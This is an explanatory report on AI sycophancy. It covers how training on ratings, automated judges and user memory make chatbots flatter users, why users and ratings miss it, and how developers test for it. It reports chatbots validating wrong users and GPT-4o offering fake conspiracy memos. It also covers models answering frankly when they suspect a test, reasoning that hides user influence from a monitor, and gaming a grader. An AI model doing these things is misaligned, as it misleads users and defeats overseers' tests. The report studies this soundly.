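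Automated judges, which many developers use in place of some human raters, can also introduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that followed such instructions. For each of 20 values, they trained one version to express the value and another to express its opposite.

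After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, against 36.9% for the versions trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points before rounding. A version with a neutral judge was in between, at 37.9%. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values because they were likely to cause trouble. With 20 randomly selected values, the gaps went in both directions. The study therefore shows that a well-meant instruction can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't show that most such instructions do.

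The gap also grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Someone who found the early gap tolerable would have underestimated how large it would become. The result is also relevant to the unidentified primary signal that OpenAI said had held sycophancy in check. If that signal relied partly on an automated judge, the judge's instructions would have affected how strongly it discouraged flattery.

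A model can become more sycophantic without any new training when it is given information about the user. To measure this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional person. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person placed just before the message. The profile raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

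A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the effect. The effect was also weaker when the researchers put a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding between the profile and the message. The increase was then only 2.42 points, compared with having neither the profile nor the conversation. Real profiles are usually vaguer than these fictional ones, and the researchers expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use.

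The profile results fit OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. They also suggest that testing models with isolated prompts can miss sycophancy. ChatGPT may answer frankly when a tester sends the café plan by itself, but praise the plan when the owner sends it and her hopes for the café are stored in memory.

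## Do people notice less obvious sycophancy?

The café owner sees only one answer, so she can't tell that a stranger would have got a franker one. Users noticed the flattery in April 2025 because it was crude and had appeared almost overnight, but milder validation may not look like flattery. The Decoder describes a test case in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that the park had no cans because visitors should take their trash with them. GPT-4o wrote, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Few people would post a screenshot of that reply as proof that something had gone wrong with ChatGPT.

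### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the trash question and thousands of others to measure how often chatbots take the user's side. They studied social sycophancy, their term for affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. If someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with them but still validates them.

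Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate for these posts is zero by design, because the researchers chose them for that verdict, and other people would probably have defended some of the posters. But the researchers found similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

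They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were on seven-point scales when the reply or chatbot was sycophantic.

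| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
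| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

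Sycophantic advice had about the same effect on people's sense of being right whether its tone was warm or neutral and machine-like. People trusted the advice less when a label said an AI had written it, but the advice influenced their judgment just as much. A developer could therefore remove the gushing style that users complained about in April and leave much of the harm in place.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the endorsement may have been warranted. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after the conversation, which may differ from what they later did.

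### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. The first experiment used GPT-4o and covered gun control, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, which also reports that the research was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. Some participants talked with a chatbot that validated their views and others with one that challenged them. Another version of the chatbot had no special instructions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*.

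Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People who used the sycophantic chatbots also became more likely to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to use them.

Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They were right that a chatbot that challenges whatever the user believes is biased, but they overlooked the same fault when it favored them. A company that asked its users to report bias would hear mainly about chatbots that disagreed with them.

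The researchers also found that people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them, but changed their attitudes because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a separate experiment on voting reform, also found that slanted information strongly affected opinions, and that a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own. People may therefore judge a chatbot by its tone while its choice of facts does more to change their minds.

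A one-sided selection of facts can be hard to notice because every fact in it may be true. Suppose the café owner thinks it equally likely that 80% or 40% of similar cafés survive their first two years. ChatGPT tells her about five real cafés, four of which survived. She could check all five and find no error. But if she treats them as a random sample, she should now be about 84% sure of the higher figure. If the true rate is 40%, a random sample of five would typically include only two survivors, and her confidence in the higher figure would fall to about 13%.

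*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes these effects mathematically and tests them on 557 people who were trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Participants did worse when a chatbot chose examples to fit their current guess than when they saw random examples that fitted the true rule. An unmodified chatbot held back discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. Even without flattery, users of the unmodified chatbot became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third.

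### Novices who used both kinds of chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates use both a sycophantic chatbot and a franker one to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students knew the basics of the subject but had some misconceptions. They wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program with a chatbot's help. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's ideas. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistakes, often in a friendly way.

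Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in their program's accuracy score with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often. But unhelpful reliance, such as applying a wrong fix that the chatbot had endorsed, took up 47.4% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the corrective one.

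The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews afterwards, twelve said they had noticed no difference, five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described a difference related to sycophancy.

Some students blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's failings. One thought they had done worse with it because they had asked irrelevant or uninformed questions. The same student said that agreement made them wary of a chatbot's answers and that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Twelve of the 24 students recalled everyday chatbots giving inconsistent answers to agree with them, but eight of them did not describe sycophancy in the chatbot they had just used. People can know about sycophancy and dislike it without recognizing it when they are busy with a task.

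Another student gave the corrective chatbot a low rating for reliability for correctly pointing out a problem. The chatbot said that the student's program was overfitting, which means learning its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The student had believed otherwise, remained unconvinced and ignored the advice.

Students did think their programs had improved more with the corrective chatbot, and that it had helped them consider more alternatives. Asking about results revealed a difference that asking about helpfulness had missed. But these students could see their programs' scores as they worked, whereas a café owner may not learn for months how good the advice she got was.

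With only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in the helpfulness ratings. The corrective chatbot also had help that ordinary chatbots lack, because another model knew the planted errors and told it which of the student's ideas were wrong. The performance gap therefore probably overstates what a company could gain by making an ordinary chatbot less sycophantic. The large difference between the two chatbots also makes it more striking that half the students interviewed had noticed nothing, even though they had used both within 90 minutes.

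### What Reddit users notice

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied people who did notice. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the r/ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025 by 54,014 people. Users described several ways to detect sycophancy:

- They looked for stock praise at the start of an answer, such as "Perfect" or "Beautiful".
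- They tested ChatGPT on things they could judge for themselves. One startup founder proposed weak business ideas on purpose and found that it supported all of them.
- They put the same question to other chatbots, such as Claude or Gemini, or compared different versions of ChatGPT.
- They asked a question in several ways and watched for answers that changed to suit the wording.

Stock praise helps people spot only the more obvious flattery. The tests can reveal milder kinds, but people usually run them when they already suspect something. They would also struggle to design a test for something they had overlooked, as the café owner did with the rent.

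Comparisons from memory can go wrong too. One Reddit user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, which is almost the reverse of what OpenAI reported.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behavior, while 9.46% expressed serious concern. Some users said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. One user, a self-described mental health practitioner, praised GPT-4o for acknowledging how far a struggling person had already come, which may be warmth rather than undue agreement.

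These percentages are rough because the researchers estimated them from lists of words, and their 73 search terms included ordinary ones such as "letter", "press" and "conversation". A list of emotional words can show that a post sounds happy, but not whether its author is happy about undue agreement. We can conclude that a fair number of people like this behavior, but not that supporters and critics are about equal in number.

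Even a perfect count of complaints would leave out the people who matter most for slower drift, because someone who never notices sycophancy has no reason to post about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two updates each give undue praise to a million people. With a crude update, 60% of them notice, half of those mind, and one in 1,000 of those who mind posts a complaint, which makes 300 complaints. With a subtle update, only 5% notice and half of those mind, but one in 10,000 of those who mind posts, because a screenshot would look unremarkable. The company sees two or three complaints, although the subtle update gave undue praise to just as many people.

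People can also notice late. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed. The user lost that confidence only when many other people began to describe ChatGPT as a people-pleaser, and then gave up on the project. In a survey a month earlier, this user would probably have reported being satisfied. The case also shows that public complaints are useful, since people who notice sycophancy can warn those who haven't.

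### Why ratings can't double as an alarm

Many people who would never post a complaint will still give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but the average rating can warn of sycophancy only if users tend to score sycophantic answers lower than frank ones. Training on ratings can cause sycophancy only if users tend to do the opposite. So if a model has drifted because people rated undue agreement highly, its average rating will make the drift look like an improvement.

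In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses 0.46 points higher for quality. If an update raised the share of sycophantic conversations from 30% to 50%, and the same difference applied, the average rating would rise by about 0.09 points. An alert set for falling ratings would not trigger, and a team that saw the rise could not tell from it whether the model had become more useful or more flattering.

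Asking users whether the model is biased might not help if they answer as Rathje and colleagues' participants did. The company could read the minority of low ratings individually, but some would come from people like the student who rejected a correct diagnosis.

Ratings would be more informative if people gave them after seeing how things turned out. The café owner who clicks thumbs-up in June might change her rating in September, when the rent is due. But by then she has probably forgotten which conversation persuaded her, and she may blame her own planning, as some of the students blamed their prompts.

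### Do people want ever more sycophancy?

Users seem to like agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. Another was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

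Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the unmodified one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unmodified one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference. Still, the results suggest that making a fairly agreeable model even more agreeable may do little to raise its ratings. If so, training on ratings would stop making the model more agreeable at that point.

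User ratings could stay flat while a model becomes much less reliable. Participants in the policy discussions gave the unmodified and strongly sycophantic versions similar ratings, but the two versions differed widely in a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The unmodified version ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, the strongly sycophantic one 8.7% and the accuracy-first one 81.9%. The participants were not relying on the model for facts, however, and might have judged it differently if wrong answers had affected them.

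Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked that the accuracy-first version disagreed or how it did so. If the problem was how it disagreed, a developer could improve the wording and keep the corrections. The accuracy-first version didn't always produce better results, either. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using a chatbot's feedback. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those with the unmodified one, but their final emails were no better.

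Some people dislike flattery. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments by Sun and Wang in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because users found it inauthentic or manipulative. About 8% of the Reddit discussions were about prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy, and some users switched to a competitor. Two students in *Invisible Saboteurs* said they always ask chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their ideas. Another had changed ChatGPT's custom instructions to put honesty before validation, but found that it still offered validation.

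If more users start adding instructions such as "challenge my reasoning", a developer could take it as a sign that the default model may have become too agreeable, even if average ratings are rising. This sign would be imperfect, because people who don't notice sycophancy won't write such instructions, and a popular Reddit post could make the instructions more common without any change in the model.

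Users can raise an alarm about sycophancy even if most of them don't notice it. If only one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had recognized a subtle fault, that would still have been 500,000 people. But their reports would have arrived among complaints about every other aspect of the product, including some from people who misremembered which version had flattered them.

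## Tests for sycophancy since the rollback

A company that can't rely on its users to report sycophancy has to test for it before release. OpenAI had no such test in April 2025, but it had a way to score sycophancy by August, when it released GPT-5. Scoring the April 25 update would probably have exposed the problem, because the flattery was crude enough to show up in almost any sample of replies. It is less certain that OpenAI would catch a similar update today. Its August 2026 safety report on ChatGPT's default models has no section on sycophancy, and even a model that scores well can still give in to its users in ways the score doesn't reveal.

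### How a sycophancy test works

A tester starts with a fixed set of prompts that invite the model to agree when it shouldn't. In the café example, these might be 300 business plans with a serious gap, each from an owner who clearly hopes for praise. The set should also include some sound plans, because otherwise a model that criticized everything would get a perfect score. A grader, who may be a person or another language model with written instructions, rates how sycophantic each reply is, and the tester averages the ratings into a score.

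A sycophancy score means little by itself, since harder prompts or a stricter grader would make any model look worse. Testers therefore run an earlier model on the same prompts, with the same grader, and compare the scores.

Spiral-Bench, a public test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, uses 30 whole conversations instead of single prompts, with a second model playing an impressionable user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that each conversation lasts 20 turns and that GPT-5 grades every reply for nine behaviors, including sycophancy, pushback and delusion reinforcement. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored above 86, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Many of the conversations are about delusions and conspiracy theories, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model would be candid about ordinary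 matters, such as a café owner's rent.

### OpenAI's scores for GPT-5

OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5 as well as to test it. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff scored the model's replies in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and used the score as a reward signal. They then compared two GPT-5 models with the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad reply.

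| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −64% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | −72% |

OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. The fast model's rate of sycophantic replies was lower than GPT-4o's by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is better evidence than the offline score because the prompts came from real users. These tests also improve on the A/B test of April 2025, which didn't measure sycophancy.

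However, the card doesn't give the rates behind these percentages. A 75% fall could be from 8% of replies to 2%, or from 0.8% to 0.2%. The comparison also presumably used the sycophantic March version of GPT-4o, so the scores don't show how much flattery was left in GPT-5.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test results. If it did, the model may have learned to satisfy that grader without becoming less sycophantic, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

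Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model reviews 100 weak café plans that leave out rent. It praises 20 outright and discusses another 20 at length without mentioning the missing rent. The grader detects praise but not omissions. After training, the new model praises only 5 plans but fails to mention the missing rent in 25 others. The sycophancy score has fallen by 75%, but the number of owners who don't hear about the rent has fallen only from 40 to 30.

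### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's later reports cover related problems more than sycophancy itself. The safety section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers disallowed content, images and mental health. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, adds tests for teenage users but has no sycophancy section. The health and alignment sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain no sycophancy score either. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't use these cards to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

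The nearest published figures come from simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these tests, another model plays a difficult user and adapts to what the chatbot writes, and a grader checks every reply against OpenAI's policies. The table below shows the share of replies that didn't comply, calculated from the compliance rates in the August card.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, first version | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
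|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Self-harm | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

These are deliberately hard cases, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, broke the self-harm policy three times as often as the version it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that this difference was statistically significant and treated the results in the other two rows as comparable. It released the model because online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three topics. It promised to keep monitoring and investigate why the offline and online results differed.

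This resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also had one warning and reassuring results from real users. The reassuring evidence was stronger this time because the online experiments counted bad replies instead of clicks. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on self-harm than any GPT-5.5 version before June. Still, bad replies are rare in real traffic, so a small experiment could easily miss an increase. If the true rate doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% of replies, a tester would need about 118,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. ChatGPT has enough traffic for that, but the card doesn't give the size of the experiments.

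There is no public record of OpenAI blocking or delaying a launch because of a sycophancy result. The clearest change it has made because of sycophancy is in GPT-5's training. OpenAI does block models for other reasons. For example, Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The ones in the published card test whether the model respects restrictions and reports its work honestly, so passing them would be weak evidence that it avoids undeserved praise.

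### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a newer method, deployment simulation, that could make a repeat of April 2025 easier to catch. Staff took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated grader then labeled the new replies. The method shows how a model is likely to respond to real users before they use it.

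The replay predicted that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It also predicted that the model would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the new replies with the originals. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as concealing uncertainty.

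A developer could grade the same replies for sycophancy. An error factor of 1.5 would not matter much for a change as large as April's, but it could hide a rise in undeserved praise from 30% to 32%. The replay also covers only the last reply in each conversation. If the older model had been frank with the café owner for ten turns, the new model would start from that frank conversation. It might have flattered her from the first message if it had written the earlier replies itself.

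### What outside testers found

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own tests on each other's models, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) included sycophancy in Anthropic's tests. A rival has less reason to overlook a fault, but the models were already public, so the tests couldn't have stopped their release.

Kirgis and colleagues tried to measure what ChatGPT users see. Most researchers test models through the API, the interface for software developers, because a program can send thousands of prompts that way. Kirgis's team instead had research assistants copy messages by hand into the ChatGPT website, then compared the results with those from the API. They ran 14 conversation starters from Spiral-Bench on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes, with another model, Kimi K2, playing the user, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants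 and GPT-5 graded each of the 1,120 replies for four good behaviors, such as pushback, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy and escalation.

On the website, GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was three times GPT-5's. In a conversation about vaccine conspiracies, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo and later a fake official denial. GPT-5's lower score supports OpenAI's claim that it was an improvement. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per reply, with each instance scored from one to three points for strength. It was also more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

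The website and the API gave different answers, although OpenAI's documentation presents the API models as a way to evaluate those in ChatGPT. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behavior through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website version behaved worse. Researchers therefore can't estimate ChatGPT's behavior by applying the same adjustment to every model's API results. The website can add its own system prompt, filters and routing to other models, and outsiders can't see which of these caused the differences.

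When Paech ran Spiral-Bench in mid-August 2025, the GPT-5 chat model in the API showed roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good on these 14 prompts. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint in early October and found far more good behavior than bad. GPT-4o's results had stayed about the same, so a change in the test probably didn't cause the reversal.

On October 3, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's default model trained to improve its replies to people in distress. If the endpoint switched to that version, that would explain the reversal, though the dates alone don't prove it. This change was for the better, but an outside tester who had approved a model in August would have been just as unaware of a change for the worse.

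The audit was small, and its graders often disagreed. The correlation between the two research assistants' scores was 0.41 for individual behaviors and 0.52 for the good and bad totals. A threefold difference between models is still credible despite this disagreement, particularly since the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. But a small change from one update to the next would probably be hard to detect with a test like this.

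### Long conversations and personal history

An average over a whole conversation doesn't show when a behavior occurs. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and became less frequent as the user's delusion deepened, while GPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end. A test of only the first five turns would have made GPT-4o look safer.

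Even 20 turns is short compared with the conversations of people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. Kirgis and colleagues also used new accounts and temporary chats, so that one conversation could not influence the next. This made the comparison fair but left out the effect of memory, which the SycoDrift results suggest could matter.

Overall averages can also hide a weakness in one subject. Willison quoted figures that Anthropic published in 2026 about people who ask Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which Anthropic described as exceptions to the general pattern. If few of a test's prompts were about spirituality, the high rate there would barely affect the overall score.

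### When a lower score means a more stubborn model

A model can also lower its sycophancy score by never changing its answer. Suppose ChatGPT tells the café owner that her budget leaves out rent. It should keep that answer if she replies that rent doesn't matter, but change it if she uploads a lease showing that the first year is free. A test that includes only the first kind of reply would reward a model that ignored the lease.

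Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, examined how closely these two behaviors are connected. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, presented either as the user's own belief or as coming from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In the main comparison, the suggestion was wrong on half of the questions, which the model had first answered correctly, and right on the other half, which it had first answered incorrectly.

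| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic judging by the first column alone, but it also ignored most suggestions from reliable sources, including ones that would have corrected its mistakes. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from those sources and most of what users suggested. We would want a model to follow good evidence nearly always and unsupported claims rarely, and neither model did. The user column includes correct suggestions too, so 78% isn't a rate of sycophancy.

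The researchers then tried to make the models less sycophantic. They told four frontier models and two small open models not to defer to the user, and also directly adjusted the open models' internal activity. These measures reduced deference to users but also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models and 0.90 among the open ones.

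A correlation could arise without a shared cause, so the researchers also intervened inside the two open models. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to giving in to users and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. But they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the 1,000 weights that contributed most to updating on reliable sources, about a third were also in the first set.

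This is good evidence that the two behaviors share some mechanisms in small models, but it doesn't show that reducing sycophancy must also reduce useful updating. The team used instructions and simple adjustments, and suggested that targeted training might separate the two. A developer can encourage that separation by testing both behaviors and aiming for a large gap between them. In the café example, that would mean reporting how often the model changes its answer when the owner merely insists and how often when she produces the lease.

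The experiments also covered only factual questions. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same weights cause excessive praise of people's work or excessive validation of their choices, so the trade-off may be weaker for the kind of flattery that people complained about in April 2025. For the same reason, a low score for factual sycophancy can't replace a test of how the model responds to business plans or personal conflicts.

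### Looking inside the model before release

Many OpenAI models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester could look there for signs that the user's opinion influenced the result, though how well this works may depend on the model and the subject. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested how well an automated monitor could detect such influence. When users suggested an answer to a moral question, GPT-5.5 often wrote that the suggestion had influenced it. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reasoned about the question without mentioning any influence, so the monitor missed more cases. On medical questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to monitor than GPT-5.5 because it more often connected its conclusion to the diagnosis the patient had proposed.

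A model's reasoning can also show that it suspects it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, this happened in 9.6% of cases for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks didn't involve flattery, but if a model recognized a sycophancy test and answered more frankly because of it, its score would understate how sycophantic it is with real users.

Some researchers look at a model's internal activity instead of its replies. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed one such method in *Persona Vectors*, a project connected with Anthropic. They had a model answer the same questions twice, first with instructions to be sycophantic and then with instructions to avoid sycophancy, and recorded the numbers that make up its internal activity. They averaged the numbers for each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, which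 they call a persona vector. The further a model's activity lies in that direction, the more sycophantic its replies tend to be.

Before release, a developer can measure whether training has moved the model along the sycophancy direction. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on many datasets and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between movement along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then showed that trait. A developer can also check the data before training, by comparing the replies in it with what the model would have written itself. If the replies in the data lie further along the sycophancy direction, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. In real chat data, this comparison flagged some examples that an automated reader had missed, including requests for romantic role-play.

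If replies with a thumbs-up lay further along the sycophancy direction than those with a thumbs-down, the second check could warn a developer before they used the clicks in training. But the researchers tested the method on fixed sets of example replies. In reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new ones, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement during training. The direction also depends on which replies the researchers used to find it, so it might fit crude praise better than an answer that leaves out the rent. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that related techniques carried over less reliably to new questions and new kinds of pressure than removing weights did.

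## Does the fast correction support optimism about slower drift?

OpenAI withdrew the April 25 update within five days of starting to release it, although the company had no sycophancy score at the time. Now that better tests exist, this correction seems to support the hope that companies will catch slower drift too, but only if that drift would be about as easy to notice and undo. The table compares the update with two cases from earlier sections and an older one in which Facebook counted each emoji reaction to a post as five likes.

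| Case | Size of change | Visible in one response? | People harmed | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 25 update | Large and sudden | Yes | Some users, number unknown | Testers before launch, then users | 3 days | 5 days |
| March version | Probably smaller, but OpenAI published no measurements | Sometimes | Possibly some of the users who had crises over the following months | Altman and some employees | About 1 month | Over 4 months as the default |
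| Simulated feedback | Large, but in one version only for 2% of users | Yes, in replies to those users | None, because the users were not real | Researchers who knew which users to check | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Facebook's reaction weights | Each reaction worth 5 likes | No | Users who saw more misinformation and toxic posts | An employee before launch, data scientists later | 1 to 2 years | Nearly 3 years |

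The table can include only faults that somebody noticed. If some drift has gone unnoticed, the true average time to detection is longer than the average in the table.

### Facebook's emoji reactions

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than they used to. The company responded by ranking posts in its News Feed by a score called "meaningful social interactions", according to internal documents that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, an RSVP to an event 15 and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor for how close the people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

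"Love" and "angry" both earned 5 points. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized a 2021 Washington Post article on the weights for making this easy to miss. But equal weights can still favor posts that make people angry. Suppose the café owner posts a photo of her new café and gets 100 likes, for 100 points. Somebody else posts a false rumor that the café poisons its customers and gets 20 likes, 20 angry faces and 5 long comments. Without the adjustment for closeness, the rumor earns 20 + 100 + 150 = 270 points, so Facebook shows it to more people, and anyone who clicked "angry" because they disliked the rumor has helped it spread.

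An employee asked in advance whether the weights would put more controversial posts in the feed. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Post's reporting, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

The sources agree on the first and last weights but disagree on some of those in between. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* dates the weight of 5 to 2017, while Metz's documents show that Facebook chose it that December and launched the new score in early 2018. Techdirt writes that Facebook cut "angry" alone to 4 points in 2018, but according to an internal note from December 2019, all reactions were still weighted equally. By September 2020 "angry" was worth 1.5 points, and Facebook planned to cut it to zero around October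 1.

Facebook noticed some other effects of the new score much sooner. By April 2018 it had found the score was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones, and by the end of September it had adjusted its strategy in 11 countries. It already tracked daily use, so a fall was easy to see. The new score looked good on most of Facebook's usual measures, including revenue and time spent in the feed. As with OpenAI's HH, the engagement figures gave the company little reason to look for a problem with the content.

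When Facebook finally set the "angry" weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Users were as active as before.

The comparison with ChatGPT is limited because Facebook was ranking posts that people had written, and its engineers could read the weights directly. Nobody can read a reward model's preference for flattery that way, so a similar fault in a chatbot might be harder to trace.

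### The optimistic argument

An optimist about slower drift could argue from the April episode in three steps:

1. OpenAI caught the failure within days.
2. Whatever exposed that failure would also expose later ones.
3. Once a company knows about a failure, it can restore a better version.

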